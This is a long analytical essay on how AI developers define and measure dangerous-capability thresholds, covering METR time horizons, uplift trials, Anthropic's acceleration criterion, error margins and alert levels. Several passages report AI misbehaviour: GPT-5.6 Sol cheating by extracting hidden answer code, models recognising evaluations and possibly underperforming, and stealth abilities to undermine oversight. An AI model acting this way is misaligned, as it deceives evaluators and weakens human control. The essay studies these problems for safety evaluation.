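A pass rate depends on the share of easy tasks in the test. Suppose a hypothetical model succeeds on 95% of attempts at difficulty level 1, 70% at level 2, 30% at level 3 and 8% at level 4. With equal numbers of tasks at each level, it scores about 51%. If 40% of the tasks are at level 1, 30% at level 2, 20% at level 3 and 10% at level 4, it scores about 66%. With those proportions reversed, it scores about 36%. If the threshold were a 60% pass rate, the same model would cross it on only one of the three tests.

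Irregular avoids this by reporting the difficulty a model can handle. Evaluators sort the tasks by difficulty, run each several times, and plot the success rate at each level. The curve usually starts near 100%, falls through a middle zone, and ends near zero. The evaluators choose a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and read off the difficulty at which the curve crosses it.

The crossing point usually falls between two levels. If $p_k$ is the success rate at level $k$ and $s$ is the chosen success line, a straight line between neighbouring points gives a capability level of

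$$L = k + \frac{p_k - s}{p_k - p_{k+1}}$$

For the model above, a 10% line crosses the curve between levels 3 and 4:

$$L = 3 + \frac{30 - 10}{30 - 8} \approx 3.9$$

A 50% line crosses it between levels 2 and 3:

$$L = 2 + \frac{70 - 50}{70 - 30} = 2.5$$

If the ransomware scenario requires level 3, where the developer draws the line determines whether the model has crossed the threshold. The line and the required level are one choice, so a criterion that gives only the level is incomplete.

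The choice also has a large effect on how real models are judged. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model at 50% success, the longest then on record. At 80% success the horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. The model therefore showed much more progress toward a threshold defined at 50% success than toward one defined at 80%.

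The success rate that counts as crossing the threshold should depend on how much a failed attempt sets back the person using the model. If a group can attack one firm after another and loses nothing when it fails, a 10% chance of success per attempt gives it about a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 attempts, so a low threshold makes sense. A group that gets only one attempt before the defenders lock it out needs a much more reliable model, so the threshold should be higher.

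This argument assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success, which may not be true. A 10% success rate could mean that the model solves every task one time in ten, or that it always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest, in which case trying again on the same target gains nothing. Irregular recommends repeating each evaluation because AI systems perform inconsistently, and the repeats also let an evaluator tell these cases apart. The overall success rate doesn't show which case applies, so it's worth publishing the results for each task as well.

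A level of 3.9 also looks more exact than it is. People decide which exercises belong at which level, and the step from level 3 to level 4 may not be as large as the step from 1 to 2. Measuring difficulty in human working time gives more natural units, though tasks that take people a long time are not always hard for a model. If a model's success rate is still above the line at the highest level, the curve never crosses the line, and the evaluator learns only that the result is "above level 4", which is saturation again. Irregular acknowledges that a single number loses information but recommends one because decisions often need it.

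### An uplift ratio

All the criteria so far score the model, whereas an uplift ratio is people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it. This criterion most closely matches thresholds about "help". In the basic trial described in METR's draft, technical people without the relevant expertise attempt safe tasks that represent weapons-related skills, with only some of the participants using the model.

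Written thresholds seldom specify how much help is enough. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is "meaningful" assistance to novices, with no ratio given. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic objects that it's unclear whether the threshold means enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. A ratio alone wouldn't settle this, because tenfold uplift could mean raising the share of novices who succeed from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, or from 5% to 50%.

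A ratio can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose 1 novice in 100 reaches the backup server without AI, and 3 in 100 do with model A. The ratio is 3, with 2 extra successes. On an easier network, 40 in 100 succeed without AI and 60 in 100 with model B. The ratio is only 1.5, but there are 20 extra successes. Model A would meet a criterion of "at least double" and model B would not, though model B adds ten times as many successful attackers for the same number of attempts.

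If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is undefined. If more than half of them succeed, no model can double their success rate, so a criterion of "at least double" can never be met. This might happen if a developer lets the control group use last year's chatbot and updates that chatbot every year.

When experts mark written plans, the ratio also depends on where the marking scheme starts. If the control group averages 20 marks and the group with the model averages 40, the uplift is twofold. If everyone gets 20 extra marks for completing the form, the uplift drops to 1.5-fold, even though the plans haven't changed. It's better to state the success rates in both groups and set the criterion on the difference between them, adding a ratio if the risk model needs one.

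People's own estimates of uplift are much weaker evidence than a trial. METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI sped up research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff with access to the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Scores for the company's models were improving at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR treated the staff estimates as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort in informal polls, and because an individual can speed up without the whole company doing so. For example, a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may spend more of the week waiting for a training run.

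### A measured effect on the world

For most dangers, waiting for an effect on the world means waiting until the harm has happened. AI research is an exception because the early effects appear inside the company that built the model, as faster progress on its next model. The company can in principle see this acceleration before it affects anyone else.

This is the basis of the second way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research, in version 3.4 of its policy. Anthropic looks for "dramatic acceleration", which requires all of the following:

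- The company observes or expects AI capabilities in general to improve at double the previous rate.
- The new rate is double both the rate the company would otherwise expect and the fastest extended progress it has seen without much help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models.
- Automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general gains in productivity.
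- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling here means fitting two years of progress into one. Anthropic's example is a baseline year in which training compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold increase in "effective" scale. Because each year multiplies the one before, two such years give

$$9 \times 9 = 81$$

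Doubled progress is therefore an 81-fold increase in a single year, not an 18-fold one. If compute still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient to make up the rest, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. This is why Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress.

Anthropic has found this criterion hard to write. It changed the wording in April 2026 and again in July, when it addressed the case where overall progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI tools. It decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might well continue instead of accelerating. The decision fits the aim of catching the start of runaway self-improvement. But it also means that a shortage of computing power could hide how much of the research AI already does, and progress could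 then jump when the shortage ends.

#### What Anthropic and METR found

In July 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold by either route. The *System card* for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reached a similar conclusion. It says the model is far from substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. It also reports that internal measures did not show a "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in development, and that external tests were consistent with this finding.

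That support is weaker than it may sound. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 over ten working days, using five tasks that included a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. It asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR said it was not checking compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

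Six weeks later, METR published its much deeper investigation. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae, METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered that share very uncertain.

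The September and November findings rest on different data, so they don't flatly contradict each other. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* recounts that the Opus 5.5 system card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the later Haiku 5.5 card put it at about 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. A developer that measures progress using only its public models will notice an acceleration late.

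Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, wrote that on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold "has already been crossed". The estimate of 1.9 is just short of 2, and its interval is wide. But the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. Given that finding and an estimate already close to 2, it would be odd not to expect a doubling.

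The strongest counterargument concerns the choice of baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress the company has seen, so a faster earlier period would lower the ratio of recent progress to the baseline.

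The answer also depends on how much of the doubling AI has to explain. The policy requires only that automation could plausibly account for a substantial part, and 80% would seem to satisfy that. The system card's phrase "AI-attributable 2× acceleration" can be read more strictly to mean that AI alone must double the pace. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the baseline. The system card also requires a "sustained" acceleration, a word that isn't in the policy's definition. Cotra's reading seems more natural under the policy's wording, unless the baseline was too slow, but under the system card's wording Anthropic could reasonably find that it had not crossed the threshold.

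Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a company report in the following weeks on where Anthropic stands relative to its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers go faster. The measured effect also depends on benchmarks, since the rate of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. METR noted that the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. An effect on the world is closer to the harm than a pass rate is, but in this case evaluators still have to estimate the effect from pass rates.

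#### OpenAI's research engineer

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement when its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

This is easier to picture than an 81-fold increase but harder to measure. An engineer might greatly help a researcher who spends all day fixing code but do little for one who is waiting for computing time. OpenAI could measure the difference by giving some researchers a human assistant and others the model, then comparing what they produce, but its framework describes no such comparison. It is also unclear from the wording how to count a model that can run as thousands of copies at once. Even if each copy is worse than a mid-career engineer, fifty of them could help a researcher more than one engineer would.

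The two companies could also classify the same situation differently. Suppose AI systems did the work of an engineer for every researcher, but a chip shortage kept overall progress from speeding up. The model would probably be High under OpenAI's wording, but this would not count as dramatic acceleration under Anthropic's July revision. The reverse is less likely, since it's hard to see how automation could double the pace of research without doing at least the work of one engineer per researcher.

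OpenAI's High threshold is therefore probably the lower bar, and crossing it has lesser consequences. It requires stronger security controls and is meant to prompt investment before self-improvement becomes critical. The critic who wanted clearer biology thresholds considers it low enough, arguing that models below it aren't frightening in this respect. OpenAI's Critical level is set at a fivefold speed-up, meaning a generation of progress in a fifth of the time, while Anthropic's threshold is set at twofold. If one company's model has crossed its AI research threshold and another's hasn't, the difference may be due more to how the thresholds are worded than to what the models can do.

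### What a complete criterion states

Most of these disputes begin with something the criterion left out. A complete one for the ransomware group could look like this, again with invented numbers:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Ten unpublished simulated company networks, each with one ordinary account to start from and a backup server to reach |
| Scoring rule | A volunteer succeeds by deleting a marked file on the backup server before the monitoring system locks the account, with no marks for partial progress |
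| Attempts | One attempt at each of two networks, with up to five days for each |
| Tools | A version of the model without refusal training, a command line, and hacking software that a small criminal group could buy |
| Comparison group | Equally skilled volunteers with the same software and a search engine, but no AI model |
| Decision | If at least 10 more attempts in every 100 succeed with the model, the company applies stronger safeguards before release; if fewer than 3 more do, it keeps the current ones; in between, it orders further tests |

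The scoring rule deserves more attention than it usually gets. One of the cyberattack benchmarks in METR's draft tests how well models find security flaws in software. Evaluators score it with F1, which rewards finding real flaws and penalises false alarms. Claude 3 Opus scored 14.1%. False alarms matter less to an attacker who can easily test each suspected flaw, so the share of real flaws found might be a better measure of how much the model would help that attacker. By that measure, the same model could look considerably more dangerous.

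The number of attempts and the tools should match what the actor in the risk model could manage. If that actor could keep trying all year, two attempts are too few, and evaluators would need to allow more attempts or lower the required success rate. The description of the comparison group should include a date, because "a search engine" in 2026 may answer questions with a language model. The example above uses the difference between the groups' success rates, which can still be calculated if nobody in the comparison group succeeds.

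Companies are most reluctant to fix the decision in advance. OpenAI does set "indicative thresholds" beforehand for its automated tests. These are scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. When a model reaches one, the Safety Advisory Group considers all the evidence, including how robust the tests were, and either decides whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or asks for deeper research. If the model stays below the indicative scores, the group may conclude that it lacks High or Critical capability and recommend no further action. Outsiders can learn from the framework who decides, but not what the scores are.

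METR's draft is firmer about the consequences. If the company can't rule out a dangerous capability, it must put the required safeguards in place or halt development and deployment until it can. It must also halt frontier development if it can't confirm adequate security within four weeks of starting the evaluations. Anthropic's AI research threshold has narrower consequences. A model that crosses it counts as "highly capable". If a risk report covers such a model and the public version omits important evidence, at least one outside reviewer must assess a nearly unredacted version. Anthropic's judgment about whether a model has crossed the threshold therefore affects how much outsiders can check.

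## Allowing for sampling error, weak elicitation and delay

Suppose a developer believes a model becomes dangerous once it can complete tasks that take a person 40 hours. The developer should act on a test result below this capability threshold. The evaluators may have run too few tasks to get an accurate figure or failed to elicit the model's full ability, and the developer may have a much better model by the next test. How far below the threshold to act depends on the size of these errors, how much models could improve between tests, and how bad it would be to act too early or too late.

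### How many failures rule out a success rate

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model, working without human help, breaks into simulated company networks less than 10% of the time. Evaluators run 10 attempts and the model fails every one. This is weak evidence, because a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all 10 attempts about 35% of the time.

If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the success rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

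$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With any higher success rate, that many failures in a row would happen less than one time in twenty.

| Attempts, all failures | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Ruling out a 10% rate therefore takes 29 attempts without a success. If the model succeeds once, the developer needs 46 attempts in total to support the same conclusion. The developer should fix the number of attempts and the permitted number of successes before the test starts. An evaluator who stops at 29 attempts if there are no successes, but continues if there is one, gets extra chances to rule out the 10% rate.

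A strict rule also produces false alarms. A model with a true success rate of 3%, well under the limit, would still fail the test about 59% of the time by succeeding at least once in 29 attempts. With 100 attempts, the developer could allow four successes and still rule out a 10% rate, and the 3% model would pass about 82% of the time.

### Why repeats on one task say little about others

All of this assumes that each attempt is a fresh draw from the tasks that matter. Running the same simulated network 29 times doesn't meet that condition. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a good illustration. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An evaluator who picked one of those tasks at random and ran it 29 times could have had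 almost a one-in-three chance of seeing nothing but failures, from a model that could do roughly half of such work. (The chance is probably a little lower, since METR normally runs each task six times, and six failures don't prove that a task is impossible for the model.)

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much information the repeats lose. For $k$ tasks with $m$ runs each,

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

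where $\rho$ is 0 if all the tasks are equally hard for the model and 1 if each task comes out the same way every time. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the tasks with mixed results, $\rho$ would be about 0.67. Six runs on each of five tasks, 30 runs in all, would then be worth about seven independent attempts, whereas one run on each of 30 tasks would be worth 30. Repeats help to estimate what a patient attacker could achieve against one target, but an evaluator with money for one or the other should usually build more tasks.

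Even 30 tasks support a conclusion only about tasks of the same kind, because a statistical bound calculated within one domain doesn't account for differences between domains. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a score on a standard set of cybersecurity questions predicts the score on other questions from that set, but attackers don't choose their problems from a set. METR (2026) found that time horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter.

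A developer can allow for sampling error in a time horizon by using its confidence interval. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. A threshold of five hours is well above the estimate but inside the interval. A developer that wants to rule out that a model has reached a threshold should compare the threshold with the upper end of the interval.

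The interval leaves out some errors. In March, METR (2026) described a modelling mistake whose correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and warned that results were becoming more sensitive to modelling choices as models saturated the tasks. The human times are also uncertain, because when METR (2026) introduced the current version of the suite in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

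### How much better the model could do

More attempts reduce sampling error but do not correct for weak elicitation. Even a thousand runs with the wrong tools can underestimate what the model could do with the right ones.

In a well-known example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type in a test called CyberSecEval 2. Barnett and Thiergart report that a project called Naptime then gave the same model new *scaffolding*, the software around a model that supplies tools and handles its output. The model exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and 100% when it had several. These figures date from 2024, and later models may need less of this help because developers train them to use tools. The example is therefore better evidence of how much weak elicitation can understate a model's ability than of how much it usually does now. But Barnett and Thiergart also note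 that scores on many benchmarks rise gradually as people find better ways to run the same model.

The margin is hard to express as a multiple of the score, because a score can't exceed 100%. Naptime's first improvement was about fourteenfold, which would turn a score of 10% into 140%. Task difficulty or task length works better. One way to choose the size of the margin is to take a model released a year earlier and compare the horizon that evaluators measured before release with the longest anyone has since achieved with it on the same tasks. If outsiders have doubled the horizon, a factor of two is a sensible starting point for the next model. The effect of further training should be measured separately, because an attacker who steals a model can retrain it and an ordinary customer may not be able to.

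The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tries to elicit close to a model's full capability directly. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists its methods as better prompts, better settings, extra training on similar tasks, ways around the model's safeguards, and scaffolding. The institute puts in more effort when the risk model involves determined, well-resourced attackers, but it says it has a long way to go before it can claim to match what such attackers could achieve.

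Evaluators can also overstate a model's general ability by adjusting their prompts and tools until it passes a particular set of tasks, then scoring it on those same tasks. To avoid this, UK AISI adjusts its set-up on one set of tasks and measures the model on another. METR does the same, and afterwards checks whether the model had a large enough token budget to finish its work.

The weight a failed test deserves depends on whom the evaluators have to outdo at drawing out the model's abilities. For misuse, they only have to outdo the attackers in the risk model, and they can have advantages such as a version of the model without refusal training. If a skilled team with that version can't complete an attack, an amateur with the public version probably can't either. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle but doubt that current evaluations draw out abilities well enough. The evaluators'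 advantage also disappears once the model leaks. A model acting on its own is a harder case, because it might use abilities that no human evaluator managed to draw out.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for conservative evaluations because other people may put far more effort into elicitation than Google did. But Google doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into machine learning research, so for thresholds in that area it may also use its own record of how much the model speeds up its work. This is reasonable once staff have used a model for months. It's less convincing for a model that finished training last week, since nobody has had time to find out how best to use it.

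A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, and then more runs or better tools might not reveal its ability. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. This makes a low score less reassuring, though it isn't evidence that the model deliberately did badly.

### A result that depended on how to score cheating

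OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a scoring rule can matter more than any of these margins. When METR (2026) tested it in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run with the same basic scaffolding. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon at 50% success in three ways:

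| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates the highest to nearly seven working weeks. The lowest put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. With a threshold of 40 hours, a developer that chose the rule after seeing the data could have reported the model as either under the threshold or far over it.

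Counting cheating as success is hard to defend for a threshold about long research tasks, because finding a hidden answer doesn't show that a model could do the work. For a cyber threshold, though, finding a hole in the test environment might be exactly the skill of interest. Discarding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. The standard rule of counting cheating as failure seems the best choice here, though it can understate a model's capability, since a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly.

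A rule fixed beforehand wouldn't have been enough by itself, since METR had one and still didn't consider any of its numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. That conclusion was probably right, but the trend is least reliable as evidence about models that break from it, and those are the models that a threshold is most needed to detect.

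So a criterion also needs a rule for inconclusive results. The developer could commit to treating a threshold as not ruled out whenever a different way of scoring cheating would move the result across it. It would then fix the bugs and rerun the affected tasks. Clearer instructions might also help, because METR thinks that prompts and exact task wording influence how often models cheat.

### Growth before the next test

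An accurate measurement still goes out of date. If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, then over $t$ months it grows by a factor of

$$2^{t/d}$$

With a doubling time of four months and six months between tests, capability grows by a factor of $2^{1.5}$, or about 2.8, from one test to the next. A developer with a 40-hour threshold should therefore set the alert near 40 ÷ 2.8, or about 14 hours. If a model scored just under 14 hours today, its successor would score just under 40 hours at the next test.

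The period should include the time it takes to respond. A METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and safeguards can take much longer to build. If building them takes three months, the developer has to look nine months ahead. Growth over that time is 4.8-fold, so the alert falls to about 8.4 hours.

Estimates of the doubling time differ. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a newer figure of 3.6 months, which would lower the six-month alert from 14 hours to 12.6. Progress could also speed up after a developer sets its margin. If growth in time horizons sped up by the factor of 1.9 that METR estimated for Anthropic's benchmark scores, a four-month doubling time would shrink to about two months, and an alert at 14 hours would give far less than six months' warning. That factor may not apply to time horizons, however, because the benchmark scores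 aren't measured in hours.

Naam argues the opposite in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reporting that the length of real tasks AI could complete at 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Real work is messier than METR's test tasks, and METR acknowledges that models do worse on messy tasks. If Naam is right, an alert based on METR's trend would go off too early for a threshold about real research.

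It makes sense to take the growth rate from the same measure as the threshold. If the threshold is 40 hours on METR's tasks, METR's trend gives an estimate of when a model will reach it. Whether such a model could do 40 hours of real research is a question for the risk model. If the threshold is about real work, the growth rate has to come from data on real work, which perhaps only the developer has.

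Six months is also a long time between tests when models arrive quickly. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express, so a developer testing every six months could have missed all three. Google DeepMind instead requires a full assessment before the first outside release of each new frontier model. For later versions, it first checks for meaningful gains and repeats the assessment if they could undermine its earlier case that the risk is acceptable. UK AISI also suggests retesting after outside developments. New agent software from a third party, for example, can make a released model more capable even if its developer changes nothing.

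### A threshold beyond the range of the test

For much of 2026, nobody could have tested the 40-hour threshold on METR's tasks. In May, METR added a notice that its suite's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks took people that long, The Decoder reported when Claude Mythos Preview reached this range. METR stopped giving precise estimates above 16 hours, though it said the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the leading public ones. A developer couldn't have used the suite to show that a model was at 30 hours rather than 50.

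An alert threshold of 14 hours was just inside the range, but the measurement was still imprecise, as Sol's interval of 5 to 40 hours shows. A developer that compared the upper end of that interval with the threshold would have treated Sol as possibly having crossed it, although Sol's estimate was below 14 hours.

METR has since updated its task suite to include tasks that would take people far longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results in November. According to Faisal, GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, which is roughly the illustrative 40 hours. Comparing the old and new figures is risky because they come from different tasks. But a developer that measured 11.3 hours in June, saw no alert, and next measured in November could well have found its model already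 at the threshold.

A threshold may concern abilities that longer tasks don't test. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. A developer worried about AI systems taking over research would need an alert for this kind of judgement as well. In either case, before adopting a threshold, it's worth checking that the test has plenty of tasks above and below both the alert level and the threshold.

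### Choosing the line by the cost of each mistake

A false alarm costs the developer unnecessary safeguards or a delayed release. A missed crossing costs whatever harm follows. Let $p$ be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, or that the developer's models will cross it before the next test. On average, acting now wastes $(1-p)C_{\text{false}}$, while waiting costs $p\,C_{\text{missed}}$. It makes sense to act when

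$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{missed}}}$$

If a missed crossing is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability of a crossing exceeds 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. A crossing is still very unlikely at that point, so most of the alarms could turn out to be false. The rule is still sound as long as the 19-to-1 ratio is right.

To turn 5% into a number of hours, the developer has to combine its margins. Here are some invented figures for the same 40-hour threshold and six-month gap:

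- Sampling error could put the true horizon at up to 2.2 times the measured one.
- Better elicitation would probably multiply the horizon by 1.5, and by 2.2 at most.
- Growth would probably multiply it by 2.8, and by 4.2 at most.

Assuming the worst about everything gives a factor of about 20 and an alert at two hours, which GPT-5 had already passed in 2025. But all three errors are unlikely to be at their worst together. Suppose they are independent, their logarithms follow bell curves, and each "at most" leaves a 2.5% chance of something higher. The alert then depends on the cost ratio like this:

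| Cost of a missed crossing relative to a false alarm | Act when the probability exceeds | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 9.4 hours |
| 4 times | 20% | 6.2 hours |
| 19 times | 5% | 4.2 hours |
| 99 times | 1% | 3.0 hours |

The alert line varies only about threefold across the table, so people who disagree substantially about the costs could still agree on similar lines. Testing every three months instead of every six would raise the 5% line from 4.2 hours to about 7.5, giving fewer false alarms for the same protection.

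How much a false alarm matters also depends on what it triggers. If quick automated tests lead to slower ones, as UK AISI intends, a false alarm at the first stage adds only a week or two of testing, so the threshold for the quick tests should be very low. A threshold that stops a release should be higher. The weakness of this approach is that the quick tests may miss capabilities that the slower ones would find, in which case the slower tests are never run. UK AISI treats whether this happens as an open question.

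### Google's alert thresholds and Tracked Capability Levels

Google DeepMind's framework follows a similar sequence. Its alert thresholds can draw on expert assessments and other information as well as test results. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response plan, usually centred on safeguards.

Google may adjust the alert or test more often if progress is so fast that the "safety buffer" is no longer adequate. Its response plan may also include updating the alert if a model sets it off but Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level still distant. Google needs some freedom to do this, because an alert on a saturated test would go off for every new model and people would soon ignore it. But the framework gives no numbers for its alerts, so outsiders can't tell whether Google has corrected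 a badly placed alert or moved one that had become inconvenient. Publishing the old value, the new value and the growth estimate behind the change would largely solve this.

Google's Tracked Capability Levels have a different purpose: they are meant to spot less extreme risks sooner (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, April 2026 update). For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the tracked and critical levels both concern people with low to medium resources, and differ mainly in how severe the harm would be. Google assesses the risk that remains after safeguards at both levels, but requires a safety case only at the critical level. It has no tracked level yet for cyberattacks or harmful manipulation.

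Google's other tracked level covers stealth and situational awareness, which are a model's abilities to get round basic oversight and to discover and use facts about its own deployment. A model reaches this level when those abilities are strong enough that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. The definition includes a margin for error because an inconclusive test result counts as reaching the level, while under most thresholds it would leave room to argue that the model hasn't crossed. Once a model reaches the level, Google periodically assesses the risk, including the risk from using the model inside the company.

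A tracked level will often give early warning of the critical level, since a model that helps with small attacks may be on its way to helping with large ones. But Google doesn't specify a minimum distance between the two levels, so a developer can't count on the warning coming in time.

### Precursory capabilities

An alert threshold is normally a lower level of the dangerous capability itself. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, proposes watching for simpler skills that the capability depends on. Its paper *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) defines these as skills without which a model could not take a given action. For example, a model could hardly deceive its overseers without some idea that it was being overseen. Apollo would arrange these skills on a scale from basic to dangerous and have developers report each one to government institutes as soon as they find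 it, before release.

In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, Pistillo (2025) proposes using the same skills as triggers, or "penultimate redlines", in company frameworks. A developer that found one of these skills in a model and couldn't make a solid safety case would pause development or deployment. A small, specific skill is easier to test for than "meaningful" assistance, and outsiders could check the result. If companies adopted a common list, they could also compare their models.

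A true precursor is most useful for ruling a harm out, because every path to the harm requires it. But it is hard to show that a skill is necessary, since attackers may have a path that doesn't need it.

Barnett and Thiergart doubt that precursors give reliable warning. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability may be smaller than the gap between tests. Both may appear together, for instance because a new elicitation method improves both at once, or the dangerous capability may appear without the precursor. Apollo defines a precursor as necessary for the dangerous capability, so the last case can't happen, and if it seemed to, researchers would have picked the wrong precursor. The other two cases can still happen, since a necessary skill may appear only a week before the dangerous capability or at the same time, so a precursor doesn't remove the need for a margin for growth.

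Pistillo considers a more practical objection, that researchers understand capabilities too poorly to agree on a list and that formal standards take too long. An international standard usually takes about three years. He replies that companies could begin with the skills experts already agree on, through the Frontier Model Forum, and leave the standards bodies to refine the list later. The early start is essential because, if time horizons double every four months, they double nine times in three years. The models covered by the finished standard would then have time horizons about 500 times as long as those of the models available when drafting began.

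## Converting scores into risk estimates, and risk limits into scores

Margins help a developer notice in time that a model is approaching a capability threshold, but they don't help if the threshold is set at the wrong level. A developer could test carefully for the ability to complete 40-hour tasks while models that can complete only 15-hour tasks were already causing more harm than anyone would have agreed to.

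*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that a company, or ideally a regulator, first set a risk threshold, such as a maximum increase in the yearly chance of an attack that does a given amount of damage. The company would then use a risk model to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the risk threshold, and make that level the capability threshold.

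When Koessler and colleagues wrote, companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. The researchers point out that a threshold set without considering attackers' access or society's defences can be too strict. Presumably, it could also be too lax.

A risk threshold also gives a company a common unit for comparing different kinds of risk. If it measures both cyberattacks and biological attacks in expected deaths or dollars, it can check that it accepts similar risks from each. Otherwise, it might unknowingly tolerate ten times as much risk in one area as in the other. Setting the limit beforehand also makes it harder for the company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along.

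### Choosing the limit, and how far to trust the estimate

Regulators disagree about how much risk is acceptable, even in industries with long experience. The yearly probability they accept for accidents that kill 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

The right limit also depends on how many dangers it covers. The US aerospace industry used to have a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic release and blast. It later switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is close to the sum of the old limits. By this logic, the limit for one ransomware scenario should be a small part of the risk a society would accept from all AI-assisted cybercrime.

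For harms that already happen without AI, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the absolute increase in risk that AI causes. It's less clear what baseline to measure that increase against. If each company can include its rivals' models in the baseline, each can treat its own contribution as small while the total risk keeps rising.

They don't want the estimate to settle the decision by itself, mainly because estimates of AI risk, which lack aviation's long record, are unreliable. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack and how well. And a company has a reason to produce a low estimate if its release depends on one.

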